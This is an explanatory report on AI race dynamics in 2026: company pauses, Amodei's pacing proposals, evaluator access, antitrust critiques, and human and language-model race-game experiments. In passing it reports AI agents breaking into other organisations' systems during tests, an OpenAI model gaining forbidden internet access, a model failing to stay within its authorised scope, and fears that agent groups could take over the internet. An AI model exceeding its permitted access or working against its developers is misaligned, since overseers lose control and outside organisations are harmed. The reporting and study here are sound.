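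That week, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. He also suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of safety talks, because Beijing could see infighting in the American government and didn't know whom to talk to.

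The US and Chinese leaders planned to hold their fourth meeting of that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still unsettled. No agreement reached by then limited how fast either country could develop AI. Through an incident channel, each side would learn about the other's accidents but not its progress. In Emery and colleagues' model, sharing news of progress would be safer if a seven-month lead counts as large, or if luck plays a big part in who finishes first.

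## What happened when developers tried to slow down in 2026?

The American and Chinese governments set no limit on the pace of AI development, so any slowdown in 2026 had to come from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work but kept releasing models.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
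| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | It released three other models |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
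| Anthropic, November | Pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller experiments and product releases |

### The July letter and the August pauses

In July, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It did not bind any company, but it gave the later debate its name. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests.

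OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. According to its *Path to Astra*, it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, six days before Astra's release. Anthropic described its own measures on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and released a new model the next day. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to resume.

### Amodei's essay and its three steps

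On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved as badly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

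Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
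2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The Los Angeles Times lists the international agreements he had in mind, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could also test models before release, limit how fast AI improves itself, or slow development as a whole.

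Only the first step included a commitment, and that step did not slow development by itself. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

Amodei's plan depends heavily on the third step. He wanted an extra year or two, but he wrote that democracies couldn't slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. American companies therefore couldn't gain two years by themselves unless the lead grew. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports, which might lengthen the lead.

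### How the other leaders replied

Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

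Altman and Musk meant different things by slowing down. Altman said that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring models and arguing carefully that they are safe both require significant resources. Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would protect people from their misuse, but it would also widen the gap between what a company has and what its rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wider gap makes a slowdown harder to sustain.

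On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said Meta had already delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

President Trump rejected a slowdown within a day. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them.

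### OpenAI's second pause and the shelved model

Eight days after the essay, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused other work with its most capable models. It restarted training on 1 October, after tightening its security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

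OpenAI didn't disclose the restart until 23 October. A rival that had paused in response would have waited three weeks longer than OpenAI did, unless it learned of it another way.

Outsiders also had little way to judge whether OpenAI was ready. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

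In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. This was the clearest case of a developer giving up a product for safety, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to customers by mid-November.

### What the companies released in the meantime

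OpenAI released three models in late September, all during its 11-day pause, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

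These releases didn't break any promise. A company can release a model it has already trained while it pauses training on the next one, and Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast. But a pause in training affects customers only months later, if at all, so it is hard to see at the time what the company loses by pausing or whether the pause slows progress.

### The White House accord

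On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord didn't require anyone to stop anything. It mainly won Trump's support for outside evaluation, in a weaker form than Amodei and Altman had promised. Trump encouraged companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. It was still unclear who would pay the evaluators and how much they would be allowed to see.

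### Did outside evaluators get the promised access?

Anthropic has mostly kept its promise, though so far to only one organisation, METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's staff had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

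METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. METR can object to those redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms followed a dispute in which both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs its approval to publish.

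OpenAI took longer and offered less, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

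Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far.

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. Two of the three employees OpenAI fired in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

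METR now has agreements with both companies, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other was keeping to a joint slowdown, without revealing trade secrets. The companies have not yet agreed to such a slowdown.

### Anthropic's delay and the missing speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

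Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to areas such as security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic had already told investors about its training delay when Lotz (2026) presented it as a revelation in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering document of 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The disclosure is good evidence that the delay was real, because it appeared among the risks to the business, where a false statement could bring legal trouble.

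Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or could tell when training began. This may go too far, because METR's staff could plausibly see whether a large training run had started. They would find it harder to judge whether Anthropic would have been ready in November anyway.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though it exempts safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

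How much a wait slows research depends on its length. Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster and its developer replaces it after 180 days. If the developer uses it from the first day, it does the equivalent of 270 days of research with the old model. A 14-day wait reduces this to 263 days, a loss of about 3%, and a 90-day wait reduces it to 225, a loss of 17%. The voluntary rule therefore slows Anthropic's research very little, while the proposed law could noticeably slow AI's contribution to its own development.

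By early December nobody had agreed to a common limit. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies also proposed different limits. Amodei wanted waiting periods, and OpenAI's leaders wanted a check on safeguards at each new level of capability.

### The planned share offerings

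Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Safety may have been the real reason, but OpenAI had other reasons to wait. It was losing far more money than Anthropic, and a listing would have required it to publish its accounts.

Anthropic, which had called loudest for a slowdown, went ahead with its public offering and became answerable to public shareholders. It sold shares at $83 on 18 November, above its planned range, and they opened at $111.50 the next day, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). Each of the seven founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: AI firm prices shares at $83* (2026).

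Investors seem to fear a general slowdown more than a short delay at one company. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after the September endorsements. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when its delay made headlines. However, MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

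### Did the companies make an illegal agreement?

Within days of the September statements, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit claims harm to paying subscribers. The argument is presumably that they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly.

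Antitrust law lets a company slow down by itself, so the case depends on whether the companies had an agreement. Four rivals endorsed the same plan on the same day, and Altman promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments. But that commitment was to admit evaluators, which doesn't restrict output. The pauses also differed in date, length and cause, and both companies kept competing with new models.

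An agreement between developers to limit the rate of progress, as in Amodei's second step, would be much harder to defend under antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption to begin work on safety. They can both be right, because a company needs no exemption to pause alone. A law that limited every developer would also avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

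### The charge of a cartel

Other critics are more concerned with who would benefit than with the law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect established companies because newcomers couldn't afford to comply. Sacks similarly objects that large developers can absorb fixed costs that don't suit the many small, customised models other businesses use. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but half that of a start-up with $100 million in annual sales.

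Foreign rivals see a similar danger. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

Amodei answers that the rules should apply to frontier companies. That would exempt most start-ups, but not those trying to reach the frontier. Small models can also be harmful, and safety advocates worry about the ones that anyone can download and alter.

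Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley add that a slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage. This is a serious objection to a limit that binds everyone, but not to a voluntary pause, which lets rivals catch up. Even a binding American limit wouldn't protect Anthropic and OpenAI from Chinese developers unless it came with restrictions on Chinese models.

Some of Amodei's positions would also be odd for someone trying to form a cartel. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that states should remain free in most areas to go further than Congress, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal law. An established company that wanted protection would probably ask instead for a single weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

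The critics have a stronger case when they question the evaluators' independence. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate.

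Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but opposes industry self-regulation, especially when it is led by the company that is winning. On this view, Amodei's motives matter little, because even a sincere leader would be a poor choice to write the rules.

### Four explanations for the slowdown

The companies may have been responding to new evidence of danger, protecting their position, making a gesture that required little sacrifice, or pushing for rules that bind everyone. These explanations lead to different predictions.

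| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Pauses follow accidents, cover the work that went wrong and end after repairs |
| Protecting incumbents | Leaders ask for rules that burden newcomers and give up little themselves |
| A cheap gesture | Companies stop only work that doesn't delay important products |
| Common rules | Companies take limited steps alone, let rivals verify them and support laws that restrain themselves |

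New evidence best explains why OpenAI paused training twice. Both pauses followed incidents involving its own agents, and the second ended after OpenAI had tested and repaired its defences. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. New evidence explains Anthropic's autumn delay less well, since Amodei said it didn't follow an incident, but his September essay shows that OpenAI's accident had influenced him.

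OpenAI's two training pauses were small sacrifices in some respects. Together they lasted about 25 days, roughly half as long as a leading model usually stays in first place, and neither stopped OpenAI from releasing new models. But giving up GPT-6.1 Astra probably lost OpenAI some sales, and moving more than 100 people away from capabilities work is expensive for Anthropic. Amodei also claims that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June and gave up much of a several-month lead. These sacrifices are larger than a company would need to make for publicity alone.

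Both companies did slow some of their work without a law, which also partly answers Sacks's dare. That counts against their wanting only protection from competitors, though they may have wanted that too. Both delayed their own work by weeks, while the rules they proposed could restrain smaller rivals for years.

Wanting common rules explains why the companies called for much more than they did themselves. In a stag hunt, a developer that isn't sure its rivals will cooperate does a little alone and asks for assurance before it does more. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". This explanation fits some of the companies' other behavior poorly. A developer that wanted to reassure its rivals would have little reason to fight for control over what evaluators publish, or to wait three weeks before announcing that it had restarted training.

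Anthropic's next decision will be more informative than its first delay. Amodei has said the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. A second postponement would hurt the company more than the first, and Anthropic would have to explain it to public shareholders while its rivals trained their next models.

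## What do people do when they play out an AI race?

In 2026, accidents, rivals and investors put pressure on developers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them explains a particular pause or release. Researchers can separate these pressures by asking people to play developers in a game with fixed rules. The players risk at most a few pounds, so their choices are weak evidence of what an executive would do. But those choices can show whether people respond to danger and rivals as the formal models predict.

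### A race with Safe and Unsafe moves

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a series of rounds. In each round, a developer chooses a Safe move, which is slower and costs something, or an Unsafe move, which is faster. Developers earn a small market benefit each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. A developer that makes Unsafe moves also risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. This risk grows in proportion to the share of the developer's moves that are Unsafe.

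The developers in this model are virtual players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most in their population, rather than working out their best choice. Some always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and others start with Safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

When the prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds. Suppose Unsafe moves are *s* times as fast as Safe ones, and a player that always makes them has a probability *p* of a setback. If everyone plays Unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it with a probability of only 1 − *p*. The players therefore do better as a group by playing Safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

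*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

For Safe play to spread, it also has to do well against Unsafe play. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. A Safe player gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe player gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, and gets it faster, but may lose it. Safe play then earns more only if ½ > 1½ × *s*(1 − *p*), or

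*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If Unsafe moves are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the players race and are better off for it. Above 78%, they play Safe without regulation. Between the two, they would be better off if everyone played Safe, but most play Unsafe.

Han and colleagues conclude that, in a short race, regulators should restrain Unsafe play only in this middle range. However, they measure welfare by the players' own average payoff, so regulation could be worthwhile at lower risks if a setback also hurt the public. The middle range also grows as more developers join, because one Unsafe player is enough to beat all the Safe ones.

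### The payoffs over nine rounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) turns this model into a game for paid participants. Two people each play a company and choose their moves at the same time. The table gives the points a player earns in each round.

| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe | Player's progress |
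|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 steps |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average length is nine rounds. The player who has taken more steps by the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, in which case they lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of their moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

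In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each earn 59 points (9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize). A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 121.6 points (9 × 2.4 + 100) if there is no setback. With a maximum risk of 10%, that player's score averages 109.4 points (90% of 121.6).

| Moves in all nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
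|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe, each gets | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One plays Unsafe alone and gets | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| One plays Safe alone and gets | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both play Unsafe, each gets | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt. A player who had to pick one move for the whole race should pick Safe at 60% only if they were at least 68% sure that their rival would too, but at 90% they would need to be only 3% sure. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only at maximum risks between about 13% and 51%, which the experiment didn't test.

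These figures suggest that people should play Safe much more often at 90% than at 60%. But players choose again in every round, and a single Unsafe move can be very profitable. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe round and eight Safe ones earn 2.4 + 8 + 100 = 110.4. Since only one move in nine was Unsafe, the chance of a setback is 10% even when the maximum is 90%. The expected payoff is therefore 99.4, far more than the 59 from staying Safe.

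A rival who copies the player's last move can take away most of this gain. If the race lasts long enough for the rival to answer with one Unsafe move, the players tie. The player who went Unsafe first then expects 54 points, less than if both had stayed Safe.

At 90%, a player can do better by staying just behind. Suppose A always plays Unsafe, and B starts with Safe and then copies A. B finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points without any risk, while A wins the race but has an expected score of only 11.8. This is an odd feature of the experiment, because coming second wouldn't protect a real developer from a disaster.

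### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online between June 2024 and July 2025, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race for a prize worth £2. Before every move, participants could see both players' previous moves, progress, earnings and risk.

The researchers preregistered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict how often those people played Unsafe.

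The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe 55.8% of the time at the 60% level and 56.4% of the time at the 90% level. A large difference between the two groups is therefore unlikely, but the study was too small to rule out a small one. At the 90% level, a winner who had played Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything. Participants' choice of gamble didn't predict their moves in the race.

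After seeing these data, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a direct comparison. But the difference was no longer clear once the researchers allowed for players being in pairs and for their age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times and differed in composition. For example, 69% of players in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that lower risk made people less careful.

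### How reliable are the patterns?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. People who started with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe more often later. Being behind seemed to matter too, but less consistently.

The table compares their main analysis with another statistical model they had preregistered. Each figure shows how the odds of an Unsafe move differed from those of a player who was level with their rival after both had just played Safe. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

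| Situation | Main analysis | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|
| Rival just played Unsafe | 1.9 times the odds (*p* = 0.001) | 1.3 times (*p* = 0.06) |
| Player just played Unsafe | 0.8 times, no clear effect | 0.5 times (*p* below 0.001) |
| Player is one step further ahead | 0.8 times (*p* = 0.11) | 0.8 times (*p* = 0.06) |

In the main analysis, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after their rival played Safe would have about a 65% chance after their rival played Unsafe. This effect is smaller and less certain in the preregistered model, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. The clearest pattern in that model is that people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to play it again, perhaps because they were trying to limit their risk.

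The paper's title overstates the evidence about falling behind. In the main analysis, being ahead went with fewer Unsafe moves only among people who had just played Safe. Among those who had just played Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign. Players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so a leader who has just done so may simply like taking the risk. The effect of being ahead after two Safe moves becomes barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis includes each player's first move.

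All these patterns are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed, so some may have arisen by chance. Even if none of 20 independent patterns were real, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had a *p*-value below 0.05. The response to a rival's last move is the most believable finding, because it was strong in every version of the main analysis and people in other repeated games often copy their opponents. To confirm the effect of falling behind, researchers would need to predict it in advance and test it in a new experiment.

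A new experiment could also test what causes players' choices. Each player's moves depend on everything both players have done so far, so the rival's last move may not have caused the response. To test this, researchers could pair people with a computer that makes Unsafe moves at random. They could also have some people play without a rival. Everyone in the original experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much competition itself increased Unsafe play.

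Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. The simulation comes close to the participants' behaviour only when players copy almost at random. With the best-fitting settings, a player has only a 52% chance of switching to a strategy that earns 10 points more. When simulated players respond strongly to payoffs, the simulation predicts almost no Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90%, but the participants played Unsafe more than half the time. The participants may have found the payoffs hard to work out, or cared more about winning than about £2.

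### A role-playing game with companies and governments

People who play Intelligence Rising have many options, including negotiating, spying on each other, recruiting researchers and starting wars. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the game held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and how to divide its research effort, and can keep these choices secret. A facilitator rules on the results, often by rolling dice. The companies are trying to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

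Most of the 43 sessions had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. AI companies arranged four of the sessions.

Several patterns came up repeatedly:

- Companies almost always raced when all their research was public. They tried to hire each other's staff and favoured projects that would speed up later research.
- Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves until the last turns. Then they rushed to do the missing safety work or tried to get others to pay for it.
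- Teams stole research from each other, so a company could lose its lead if it had spent too little on security.
- More than one team often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn. Each then had to roll for safety, and one failure was enough for the story to end badly.
- In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew about the dangers of AI and had discussed them during the game. Teams did sometimes pause earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often prevented a catastrophe. It may be easier to stop when the most advanced AI is still some way off.

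### How agreements broke down

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology together. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more work into inspections, but at least one team with substantial research resources usually cheated anyway. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example of this deception in which Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

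Governments often began negotiating only near the end, when one side was about to win. They rarely found terms that satisfied both sides, and some hurried agreements collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict within minutes. A change of president could also end an American commitment, especially when a Republican replaced a Democrat.

The facilitators thought agreements worked best when teams built trust early, set up strict inspections and guaranteed that the losing country would keep its government and values. Such a guarantee would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, the loss from coming second. But the facilitators thought that making sure the winner kept its word would take unprecedented cooperation on technology that both countries treat as a national security secret.

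### What the facilitators' memories can show

These lessons come from three facilitators who also designed the game and helped write the paper. Each listed what they remembered, and then they grouped their answers. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions and written a client report for about a quarter. They give few counts, so readers can't tell what "usually" or "quite a few" means in numbers. The three had also been comparing notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be.

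Some of the patterns follow partly from the game's rules. The designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and they set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality. The paper leaves out sessions of a newer version, whose ready-made policies might have helped governments respond sooner.

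Most sessions took place online or in Europe or the United States, and players in them were more comfortable in Western roles. Teams playing China tended to be cautious and consistent about safety, but this shows only how the players imagined the Chinese government would behave.

The finding that no team delayed deployment is probably more reliable than the claims about what happened often, because facilitators would probably remember an exception. But teams usually made this choice at the end of the game, when a team that waited might not get another turn and no one would face the consequences. A developer deciding whether to release a real model has to consider how its customers, staff and regulators will respond.

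## What do language models do when they play AI developers?

Researchers can have language models play hundreds of races for little money, and can change one sentence of the instructions and run the same race again. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the two-player race game that people had played in an earlier experiment, keeping the same rules and payoffs. The team includes both researchers who ran the earlier experiment.

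Before each move, a model reads the rules, the current state of the race, and both players' last moves, then answers Safe or Unsafe. A separate program keeps score. Each of the seven models played 30 races against a copy of itself. Most are small and cheap, and the two Claude models are the most capable.

### How often the models played Unsafe

The table shows the share of moves that were Unsafe. The first column of figures covers the first five rounds at all risk levels. The other two columns cover whole races for the models and the second round onwards for people.

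| Player | First five rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Nearly all | Almost none |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 56.7% |
| People | 56% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 100% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 69.9% |

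The three Gemini models played Unsafe less often when the risk was higher, while the two small OpenAI models hardly responded to it.

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the best strategy under the game's payoffs, which for two identical players is to play Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% and Safe when it is 60% or 90%. It played Unsafe 33% of the time overall, which matches playing Unsafe only at the lowest of the three risk levels. But Opus 5 always played against a copy of itself, so it never faced a rival that raced while it held back. Its restraint at high risk doesn't show that it would trust a different player.

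### How varied was each model's play?

Players with the same average can play very differently, so Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar five-round sequences without using information about who produced them. It found 11 groups, and people appeared in all of them. GPT-5-nano had 95% of its sequences in three mostly Safe groups, and Opus 5 had all of its sequences in two. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with about half its sequences too unusual to fit any group.

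A second algorithm predicted the source of each sequence. It was right for 97% of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's sequences but only 33% of people's, because different people played like different models.

This supports the paper's title, but the comparison is uneven. The human data come from 340 people who each played once, while each model played 60 times (two seats in each of 30 races). We would expect one person who played 60 times to be more consistent than 340 strangers. Together, the seven models range from very cautious to very aggressive, so a simulation with several models might match the variety of human play better than a simulation with one.

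The language models also differed in what their moves depended on. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, then measured how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions. For people, the rival's last move contributed 48%. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players contributed the most (44%), and for two of the Gemini models, the level of risk did.

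Claude Sonnet 5 looked most like people, with 51% of the weight on the rival's last move. Opus 5 had 43%, but it probably wasn't copying its rival. Both copies of Opus 5 played Unsafe at low risk and Safe at high risk, so the rival's last move reflected the risk level.

### How a persona changes play

In other races, Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive. The sentence had six versions, from very cautious to very willing to take risks, based on the gambles that the human participants had chosen between.

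On average, people played Unsafe between 49% and 62% of the time, whichever gamble they preferred. The description greatly changed the models' play. The table compares its effect with that of raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90%, which Pham and colleagues measured in separate races.

| Model | Change in Unsafe play when the risk rises | Change when the executive goes from most cautious to boldest |
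|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | +2 points | +51 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −1 point | +98 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −46 points | +63 points |

Claude Opus 5 rose by 82 points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 61 between the most cautious and the boldest executive.

A model that plays boldly after reading that its executive is bold is following an instruction, so the result doesn't show that the model itself favors risk. This is a problem for anyone simulating a real company, because describing its chief executive as a risk-taker largely determines how the company will play.

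### Races with three to five players

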